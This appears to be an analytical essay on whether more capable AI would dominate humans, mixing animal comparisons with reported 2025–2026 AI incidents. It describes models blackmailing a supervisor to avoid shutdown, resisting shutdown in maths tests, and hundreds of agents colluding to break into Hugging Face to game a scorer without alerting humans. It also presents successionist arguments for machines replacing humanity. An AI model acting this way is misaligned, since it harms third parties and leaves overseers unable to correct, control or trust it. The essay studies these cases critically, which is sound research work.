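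Like gorillas and unlike rats, humans are large animals that breed slowly and need a lot of land. But there are more than eight billion humans, they live almost everywhere, and they eat almost anything, so they might be about as hard to exterminate as rats. Rats, however, have survived everything people have done to them without gaining any say over how people build cities. Survival of that kind would be a poor substitute for humans' control of their own future.

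Being useful to humans has made some animals very numerous. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that livestock account for about 60% of the mass of all mammals, humans for 36% and wild mammals for 4%. *The Global Biomass of Wild Mammals* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2023) put the wild share nearer 6%, with humans at about 390 million tonnes, domestic mammals at 630 million, wild sea mammals at 40 million and wild land mammals at 20 million. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all its wild land mammals. The same research group estimated in 2025 that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals combined at the time.

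Cattle are the largest part of the livestock total, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. Farmers feed cattle, protect them from wolves and pay for their medicine, but also decide when each one dies. This may be *mutualism* if measured by number of descendants, but a maker who hoped to keep some independence would judge the relationship by other measures.

Mountain gorillas are an example of a species that humans care for. In the early 1980s, about 250 lived in the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet. Surveys in 2015 and 2016 found 604 there, and a 2018 survey found another 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins et al., 2011) compared groups that guards visited every day and vets treated when necessary with groups that had only ordinary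 protection. Between 1967 and 2008, the groups with daily care grew by about 4.1% a year, while the others shrank by about 0.7% a year. At those rates, a hundred gorillas would become about 270 in twenty-five years with daily care and about 84 without it.

The gorillas also earn money. Rwanda has charged tourists $1,500 each to spend an hour with them, so it is hard to say how much of their protection comes from affection and how much from business. Most other gorillas have neither advantage. Surveyors estimated that the population of Grauer's gorillas in eastern Congo fell from about 16,900 in the mid-1990s to 3,800 by 2015, though a later study raised the estimate to 6,800. War, mining and hunting for meat caused most of the decline. Miners generally have nothing against gorillas, but they eat the animals they can find in the forest.

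*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* predicts that even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, partly because dealings between species have so often ended without catastrophe. The paper is right about that record, but Grauer's gorillas show that being ignored is safe only if the stronger party doesn't want the same land. How fast an animal bred and where it lived also seem to predict its fate better than how people felt about it. Rats have survived centuries of hatred, and the moa died out even though hunters who liked its meat had reason to want more of them.

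### Intelligence, tools and authority

Pinker thinks the gorilla comparison mistakes intelligence for an all-purpose power. In Popular Science, he describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain areas. A machine would have to acquire that knowledge by testing ideas against the world, no matter how fast its chips were. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a better chip but then has to wait for someone to build the factory. Kelly (2017) calls ignoring such delays "thinkism". He writes that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and biologists would still have to wait for cells to grow.

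These are good reasons to expect a slower rise than some writers describe. They don't show that the rise would stop at the human level, because human scientists have to wait for cells too. Pinker adds that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat". That is probably right for now, but developers sell AI systems so that people will cooperate with them. If an AI designed better chips, plenty of companies would be willing to build a factory to make them.

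Kelly's other objection, that intelligence has many dimensions, applies to animals too. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns. Russell accepts that it is meaningless to ask whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than Google's search engine, but he calls Kelly's argument "cold comfort" to chimpanzees, however good their short-term memory may be. Experiments published about a decade before his article had already cast some doubt on the chimpanzee example, since people who practised one of the memory tasks did about as well as the best chimpanzee. Russell could make the same point with the squirrel, whose memory doesn't help it when someone cuts down the oak.

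*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* offers a more careful version of Kelly's view. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and denies that any single number can measure it. On this view, a system may be outstandingly intelligent yet fail at something obvious, or excel at an IQ test yet be incompetent at other tasks. Makers who judge a system by one ability might therefore dismiss a dangerous machine because it miscounts the letters in a word, or put one in charge of a power grid because it writes excellent essays.

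Kelly also notes that industrial machines as a class outdo humans at every physical feat, although no single machine does everything better than an average person. But a chainsaw, a bulldozer and a truck can clear a forest together without being good at each other's jobs. Specialised AI systems could outmatch people in the same way. It is less clear whether they would do so against people's wishes, because specialised tools need not share an aim.

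Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that the ability to perform tasks belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools, its language and the people around it. Without that context, the agent usually loses the ability. Ngo's modern human, stranded in the stone age, still has a modern education but no steel, antibiotics or colleagues. An AI system's context includes electricity, computer chips and a network connection, all of which people currently supply. This gives its makers a good deal of leverage, at least until machines also run the power stations and chip factories.

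*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, attributes human power to technology rather than biology. Our bodies and brains have barely changed since prehistoric times, but modern people can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. The methods they suggest include audits, monitoring, limits on what each system can access, and circuit breakers that shut a system down when it passes a safety threshold. Their later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between improvements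 in AI and their effects on society, in which much depends on how people deploy AI.

They also argue that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. Chess is an exception, since someone using a chess program can hardly do better than play its recommended moves. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

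The distinction between capability and power is usebecause it draws attention to the decisions through which people give machines power. The comparison with AI-assisted humans is less convincing because it assumes that the AI is helping them, which is in dispute if its aims conflict with theirs. A king with a brilliant general may be more powerful than the general alone, but only as long as the general obeys him. And if more tasks turned out to be like chess, the person would contribute little to the partnership beyond approving what the AI does.

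In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) writes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He attributes Donald Trump's power to the hundreds of millions of people who regard his government as legitimate, and notes that physicists, who are presumably better at abstract reasoning, don't run any major country. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

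If an argument defines capability by results, so that Stalin's army counts as part of his capability, then "the more capable party has more power" is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything about machines. The claim is informative only if the two parties start with similar resources and one of them achieves much more. Trevithick's story suggests that a single clever agent often wouldn't achieve much more, at least in its own lifetime.

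Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, rather than one AI to outthink everyone. A commenter on his essay replies that thousands of nearly identical AI copies could each have a physicist's understanding and a politician's social skill, and all share the same goals, so they wouldn't need politics to combine different people's talents. But the copies would still have to gain people's trust or become able to do without it. Patel's automated companies might gain it just by being cheap and reliable.

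### How much one dominant species can establish

Humans drove the moa to extinction, bred cattle and protected mountain gorillas, so the dominant species is the same in every case. More animals on the list would not be independent evidence of what a different dominant party would do, just as a thousand operations by one surgeon are little evidence of how the next will perform. Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for estimating how often something happens when you start with no idea of the rate. After s successes in n trials, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If humans are one case in which a far more capable species gained control, the estimate is 2/3. If there were five hundred separate cases, all with the same result, it would be 99.8%.

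Even 2/3 gives the comparison too much weight, because the rule assumes that the next case will be like the last. Humans had big brains, skilful hands, language, large cooperative groups and an appetite for meat, and we can't rerun history to find out which of these were necessary for their dominance. Neanderthals come closest to a test. Their brains were about as big as ours, and they disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. But researchers variously attribute their disappearance to small numbers, climate, competition and interbreeding, which left most people outside Africa with about 2% Neanderthal DNA. If an appetite for other animals' meat and land was essential to human dominance, a machine without one might behave quite differently, though it would still need electricity and space for its computers.

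Humans also differ from gorillas in ways that could help them. They already have language, science and weapons, and they can influence the design of the machines they build. A machine might therefore need a much larger lead in intelligence over humans than humans have over gorillas to gain the same kind of power, though nobody has a way to measure these leads. If people voluntarily handed over their institutions, a slight lead might be enough. Evidence from other animals can't show how large a lead would be needed, because no other species has deliberately put humans in charge of its affairs.

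Humans, who lack large claws and great strength, came to decide the future of nearly every other large land animal, mostly without planning to. This one case is enough to show that a species can become dependent on a more powerful one, but it is much weaker evidence of how the more powerful species will use its position. Within the same few centuries, people exterminated the thylacine, greatly increased the number of cattle, and saved the mountain gorilla, which has no way to make them continue protecting it.

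## What AI systems have done so far

The fates of other animals show only what humans do with power. Researchers can study a different kind of agent by giving an AI system a goal, putting an obstacle in its way and watching what it does.

By late 2026 the most capable systems outperform experts at some of the tasks that Carlsmith listed as sources of power. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score on an earlier version of that tier was about 5% in July 2025. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These findings cast some doubt on Narayanan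 and Kapoor's expectation that AI would have no meaningful advantage over trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests, but they don't test it directly, because a donation need not be against the donor's interests.

AI systems still depend on people to choose the work and judge the results, even in AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*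 (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. People have therefore built machines that outperform them at some important activities, but not yet at running a company or a laboratory without help.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's email. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which Claude 4 learned from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

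*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recalls that models from across the industry sometimes behaved badly. Anthropic reports that the highest rate of blackmail was 96%, for Claude Opus 4. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement but had no other conflict with the company, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Explicit warnings in the instructions did not reliably prevent the blackmail.

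*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reran the scene with specially trained versions of two Qwen models. With no goal in its instructions, the larger model used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs. Telling it that the scene was real made no clear difference. It then used blackmail in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where the researchers put that statement.

The researchers also tested a model with each of four goals. Only the goal that put results above ethics raised the blackmail rate, from 11 of 60 runs to 23 of 60, and only when it appeared in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. Across the other three goals, the model resorted to blackmail in 19 of 180 runs, no more often than with no goal. The samples are small, but they suggest that having a goal mattered less than having permission to ignore ethics.

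Anthropic has since changed its training, and reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes a post in which the company blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Training Claude on examples of good behaviour was not enough to fix the problem, but teaching it why the bad behaviour was wrong worked better.

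This gives the design objection some support, because Anthropic found a fault, formed a theory about its cause and removed it within months. But Anthropic knew which test it wanted its models to pass, so their results on that test are a poor guide to how they will behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Tests of shutdown

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran a simpler test. As Thorstad describes it, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

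Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task brought the rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were struggling with two conflicting orders. In their test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's because it counted a model as disobedient even if it only stopped to save its work. When warned that it must allow shutdown, Gemini complied in 84% of runs. When the instructions made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task, it complied in all 1,000, even if the researchers added that they would wipe it and replace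 it with a newer model. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

The researchers also repeated the test with the unclear instructions but scheduled the shutdown for after the task ended. All three models then complied every time, so their earlier resistance probably came from trying to finish the task rather than from fear of being shut down.

Palisade's researchers broadly agree with this explanation. They never claimed that the models had a will to survive, and think that something like a drive to complete tasks produced most of the resistance. But they don't think clear instructions fully solve the problem, because their own wording did not bring resistance to zero in every model. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording, it reduced resistance less than their own wording did.

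The explanation is evidence against a survival instinct, which may reassure people who feared one, but Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would resist shutdown without it. If a model resists only because of a task someone has given it, that person can also tell it that shutdown comes first. This works well for dangers the person has thought of, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. For example, an instruction about shutdown would not stop the model from reading private files to finish its task.

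Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But he does not think this is much evidence that they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe. The maths problems were a single task in a single study, and nothing serious depended on them. He also argues that the resistance came largely from Grok 4, and that DeepMind's clearer instructions removed it in the models DeepMind tested. But DeepMind did not test Grok 4, and Grok 4 stood out only after the researchers had told every model to comply. Before that, the three most capable models had each resisted in most runs.

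In a University of California study that Fortune (2026) describes, AI models acted to keep *other* models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how humans protect loved ones and strangers, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP, and cautions that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or intention to survive.

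### Washoe, Nim and the chatbots

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, reportedly signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar successes until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything that his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was sixteen signs asking for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

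In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute see the same faults in research on AI *scheming*, the secret and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They say this research has too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, and no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that its language assumes the models have humanlike minds. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, and some models then disabled an oversight mechanism. Without a comparison using milder instructions, it is hard to tell whether those models were scheming or doing as they were told.

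Summerfield and colleagues say they want better research because they take the risk seriously. They think AI could come to scheme, since developers can reward the wrong thing, models can copy the many schemes in human writing, and agents already set their own intermediate goals. The shutdown tests partly meet their demand for controls, because both teams varied the instructions and found that this greatly changed the results.

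The comparison with apes has a limit. Terrace wanted to know whether Nim understood language, so it mattered whether Nim was only imitating signing. People who give a model access to their email also care what it sends. A blackmail letter could harm the victim even if the model sent it only because it had read many stories about blackmail.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in April 2026, examines how such experiments turn into frightening stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a human to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and had lied to him about being a robot. GPT-4 did make up the lie, but transcripts show that researchers told it to hire someone, gave it a false name and a credit card, and helped when it lost track of the plan.

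The article also questions a story that Hinton told at the Royal Institution in July 2025, about a chatbot that copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers would replace it. "This thing really doesn't want to be shut down," he said. In the transcripts that Quanta Magazine examined, from the testing company Apollo Research, the chatbot had instructions to promote renewable energy at all costs, and a company email explained that its replacement would not. Hinton told the author that he had relied on a paragraph in Anthropic's published description of Claude 4. He also fell back on the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not depend on transcripts.

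The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that people don't work this way. Someone fetching a cup of coffee does not first try to accumulate all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further and argued that a machine could care about survival only if it had something like a body that would fall apart without constant effort. Survival would then be its central concern rather than a step towards something else. He may be right about what caring requires, but a machine could avoid shutdown without caring about anything.

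The article concludes that there is no reason to fear AI developing a will to live and destroying people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. Three months after the article appeared, a large group of AI agents took drastic action that nobody had told them to take, in pursuit of a modest goal.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. A fault in the test made some of their tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

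Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the messages and reasoning that the agents had written while working. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed interest in the program that would score their work, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. Understanding the scoring program seemed to be the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, although METR thinks these motives were often hard to separate.

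Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from its own evidence. The company described the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat the evaluation, in a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The attack was also pointless. The agents broke into another company to learn how to fool a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the scorer would read through their work and disqualify cheats.

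The agents did limited damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials used by its services, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. The agents also broke into a computing environment rented by another company's customer, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems.

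Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart the company's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulative. Such doubts rarely stopped them, and one agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents in about 1,300 transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

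METR relied on AI models to sort most of this material, and its staff did not have time to check every classification. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with METR. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though METR believes OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out what the company has still not disclosed.

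Anthropic had this problem too. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent in training got around a limit on its internet access to consult an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI paused other work with its most capable models.

### Stories, orders, sub-goals and drives

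A model that *imitates* continues the kind of story it seems to be in. The blackmail scene, with an affair, a deadline and a threatened machine, could come from a thriller, and Anthropic's account of the cause fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, changing what a model learns from such stories should change its behaviour, as Anthropic's new training apparently did. Imitation may also explain why models protected other models in the University of California study.

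*Obedience* explains the cases where people more or less asked for the behaviour. GPT-4 hired a human because researchers told it to. The chatbot with the renewable energy goal was told to let nothing stand in its way, and the Qwen model became more willing to use blackmail when its instructions put results above ethics.

A *sub-goal* is something nobody asked for that helps with the task. The models in Palisade's test were told to solve problems, and staying on helped them do so. This case is close to obedience, because the instructions also left unclear which order came first. The Hugging Face attack is a clearer example, since the agents recognised that their orders did not cover it. The interest that 66 agents showed in shared infrastructure and credentials is also power-seeking in Turner's sense, on a small scale, because access to more computers helps with many different tasks.

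A drive to survive would appear even when it did not help with a task, and would be hard to remove by instruction. The evidence for such a drive is weak. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted shutdown once they had finished their work. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others, which is not how frightened animals usually behave. One had a very large budget left and hesitated, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

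These agents did tend to help one another, which nobody seems to have trained them to do deliberately. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, passed on their notes as their runs were ending, and pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. METR saw no sign of free-riding. It did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so the behaviour could be imitation of human comradeship, a habit that training rewarded, or a sensible strategy for agents with a common problem.

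Machines' loyalty to one another may matter more to their makers than any fear of death the machines have. Salib and Goldstein thought that copies of one system might act as a single player. These agents came from more than one model and had different tasks, yet more than fifty were working together within hours of the first message. They sometimes quarrelled, and one agent's objection could stop another, but they asked the group for permission when they could have asked people.

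### How developers and outsiders rate the risk

In an October 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times. More recently, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company may have commercial reasons to play down a danger or, as Quanta Magazine suspects, to exaggerate it as advertising. Shelving a product costs money, so it is better evidence of what a company believes than a rating is.

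METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to keep it running despite serious attempts to find and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months. The companies could have withdrawn without public notice, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims, though only ones it considered weakly supported and of little relevance.

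In a progress report for June, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face intrusion the following month was extreme, but as far as METR could tell, it was done for a test score rather than for long-term power.

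Gardels takes a darker view of the intrusion in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, which draws on an interview with Russell. Russell describes the transition as a point after which "we no longer have a say in what happens". The intrusion did not reach that point, because Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. But Russell also describes an earlier threshold, when the time left before that point becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the problem of control. Most people he talks to think we have already passed this threshold. They could be right even if every incident so far had been harmless, because the claim is about how fast research on AI capabilities and research on control will progress.

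### Indifference, aggression and stronger machines

The agents wanted something they thought Hugging Face had, and the company's wishes made little difference to them. METR did not identify hostility towards the company or people as a motive. The agents resemble a farmer who clears the gorillas' forest more than a rival for the gorillas' territory. However, their decisions not to email the researcher and not to delete the company's machines suggest that they gave other people's interests some weight, but usually too little to change what they did.

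Blackmail looks more like aggression because it threatens a particular person. But the model's supervisor was an obstacle, and a threat was a way to remove it. This is closer to overpowering someone than to ignoring them, though it doesn't require anger or a wish for rank. The tests therefore give little support to Altman's picture of two species competing for dominance. They also show that the projection objection cannot settle the matter, since systems without any clear desire to dominate have made threats and broken into other people's computers.

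This is a poor basis for predictions about superintelligence. Present agents have almost no chance of taking control, so the fact that they haven't tried is weak evidence that stronger ones would refrain. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. In the shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a trick.

A model that never resisted shutdown in a test may still do so on rare occasions. If a model resisted with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 independent runs would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. Gemini's perfect record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate of more than about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a million shutdowns a year would lead to 3,000 cases of resistance. This estimate also assumes that the agents would face the same instructions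 and kind of task as in the test.

Bad behaviour by present systems is an uncertain guide to how more capable ones will behave, too. Some of it came from confusion, which greater capability might fix. A more capable group of agents might have realised that OpenAI was not checking their work and left Hugging Face alone, but it might also have cheated without anyone finding out.

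## Whether every intelligent species would reach the same fear

The people who shelved a model or paused a training run in 2026 were human, and so was everyone who had warned them. The claim that any species clever enough to build such machines would inevitably come to fear them is much stronger. The species would have to notice that its future increasingly depended on the machines' goals, and regard that as a loss. For the fear to make any difference, the species would also have to act on it. People can fail at each of these steps with smoking. Some never learn that it causes cancer, some know and don't mind, and some badly want to stop but don't.

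### What an elephant engineer would notice

In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun suggest that descendants of elephants or orangutans might think of intelligence mainly as something that helps individuals cooperate. Female Asian elephants live in close groups with no clear hierarchy and no ruling matriarch. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance.

The males fit this picture less well. Male elephants often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate, and male orangutans sometimes fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. If so, elephants able to build machines would be familiar with dominance from their own males, but they would have seen the biggest animal win rather than the most intelligent, so they might worry about a very large machine and pay little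 attention to a very intelligent one.

They could still reach the species-dominance argument by another route. Elephants push over trees to feed, and the birds nesting there must move, even though the elephants aren't hostile to them. An engineer who thought about this could see that a stronger party may ruin a weaker one's home while pursuing something else, and she might then realise that her machines would soon be stronger than she was.

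That reasoning doesn't require her to be aggressive, and no premise in AI Impacts' summary of the argument is about the makers' temperament. The only conflict in the summary is over who uses a piece of land, which can arise without either side wanting to dominate the other. A peaceful species could therefore follow the argument just as well as a violent one.

To fear its own artifacts, a species would need to understand that other agents may want different things, and to have some experience of what happens to the weaker party when they do. Any species that builds computers probably has both. Computers require mines, factories and knowledge from many generations, so their builders must be able to cooperate, which involves working out what others want. Their mines and factories would also have displaced other creatures. Solitary orangutans would have to become much more sociable before they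 could build AI, so the engineers in this thought experiment might not be much like orangutans.

But a species may never draw a conclusion that it is capable of drawing. Humans had kept horses and dogs for thousands of years before Butler imagined people in the animals' position. Temperament affects which possibilities come to mind, so a species that rarely fought might not wonder what a stronger stranger would do.

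Temperament could also affect how convincing the argument seemed. Suppose a trusting species initially puts the chance that its machines' aims are dangerous at 1%, and a suspicious one puts it at 30%. Both then see an incident that is ten times as likely if the aims are dangerous as if they are not. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds by ten. The trusting species should now estimate about 9% and the suspicious one 81%. After three such incidents, the estimates are 91% and 99.8%. In this example, temperament only delays agreement, but the delay could be fatal if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, makers get only one real attempt.

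### Why makers would mind

Makers who noticed their dependence might not object to it, since a dog with a kind owner is dependent and may be perfectly happy. But if control is the ability to set and achieve goals, as Chin and colleagues define it, makers who want anything beyond today have a reason to keep it. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine has a similar reason to stay on. An elephant who cared nothing for rank but wanted her herd to have water in the next drought would need some say over where the water went. Anyone who expects machines to seek power because of instrumental convergence should therefore also expect makers to mind losing it.

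Other reasons can outweigh that one. If the machines found water more reliably than the herd, the elephants might gladly leave the job to them, as airline passengers leave the flying to a pilot. Makers might also think it wrong to keep control. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. Makers who believed their machines were persons might feel obliged to free them, even at some risk to themselves.

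Whether a species fears its artifacts also depends on how far into the future it cares about. A common octopus lives for only about a year, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. Octopus engineers might understand that their machines would take over in thirty years and see no reason to mind. Intelligence alone would not make them care about a future they would never see. Many humans do care about what happens after they die, often because they have children.

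### The case for being succeeded

Some humans notice the dependence and don't count it as a loss. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the title phrase for future robots. He expected them to outgrow humanity and inherit the world, and thought people could be as proud of them as parents are of children who surpass them. *Successionism* is the view that it could be acceptable or even good for more capable machines to replace humans.

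Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, made a similar case in an interview with Patel. He argued that:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

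Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. His fourth step is almost what Russell fears, so the two largely agree about who would end up with power. Patel accepted all four steps in the interview, though he has since argued that intelligence and power are different things, which would weaken the fourth.

Sutton thinks people can choose to call the machines "our offspring" and celebrate what they achieve, or to be horrified. He places AI in a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing beings it designed. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace this "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" and warns against centralised control based on fear. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also considers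 it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

He doubts that most people have much control to lose. He told Patel that they already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and that humanity's record so far is not very good. This is a fair point about individuals, but as Kulveit and colleagues argue, governments' need for human work protects even people who never influence a decision.

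### Objections to successionism

Patel replied that kinship is not enough. If the next generation were going to be Nazis, he argued, nobody would be comforted that they were our descendants. Sutton had said that the present is bad enough to make him open to change, and Patel answered that a Russian who hated the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of revolution was coming. He thought people should try to give AI good values without planning its whole future, as parents do with their children.

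Sutton asked in return whether there are any universal values to teach, and said people should avoid feeling entitled to have things their way because they were here first. This is a good challenge. If beings much wiser and happier than humans were possible, someone who insisted that humans must stay in charge forever would have to explain why. But that argument only supports accepting wiser and happier beings, and a machine could be capable enough to replace humanity without being either, such as one that turned the Earth into paper clips.

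The successors might not experience anything, either. Carlsmith says nobody yet knows when there might be "someone" inside a language model to speak back. If there never is, the machines could fill the galaxy with laboratories and telescopes, and no one would enjoy what they discovered.

Comparing machines to children makes succession sound gentler than it might be. Parents expect to die before their children anyway, and few children hasten their parents' deaths. Parents also know much of what children are like. Carlsmith warns that developers will train AIs to seem human and that AIs may have incentives to seem more like kin than they are. If he is right, the makers' feeling that a machine is their child would be poor evidence of how it will treat them.

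Sutton's belief that succession is inevitable doesn't support his optimism, since people can be certain something will happen and still dread it. His first step, that humanity has no single view of how to run the world, doesn't make succession certain either. Governments with very different views agreed in 1987 to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though that agreement was much easier than one on AI would be, because manufacturers could make substitutes.

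Sutton said that change should be voluntary. This would be hard to ensure, because one company could build a successor to humanity without everyone's consent.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

De Garis expected disagreement about succession to start a war. His *Cosmists* want to build artilects. Human concerns seem pathetic to them in a universe with a trillion trillion stars, and building something godlike would be a scientist's religion. His *Terrans* want to stop them because artilects might come to see humans as pests and would be too complex to predict. The Terrans also call the Cosmists supremely selfish for risking other people's lives along with their own.

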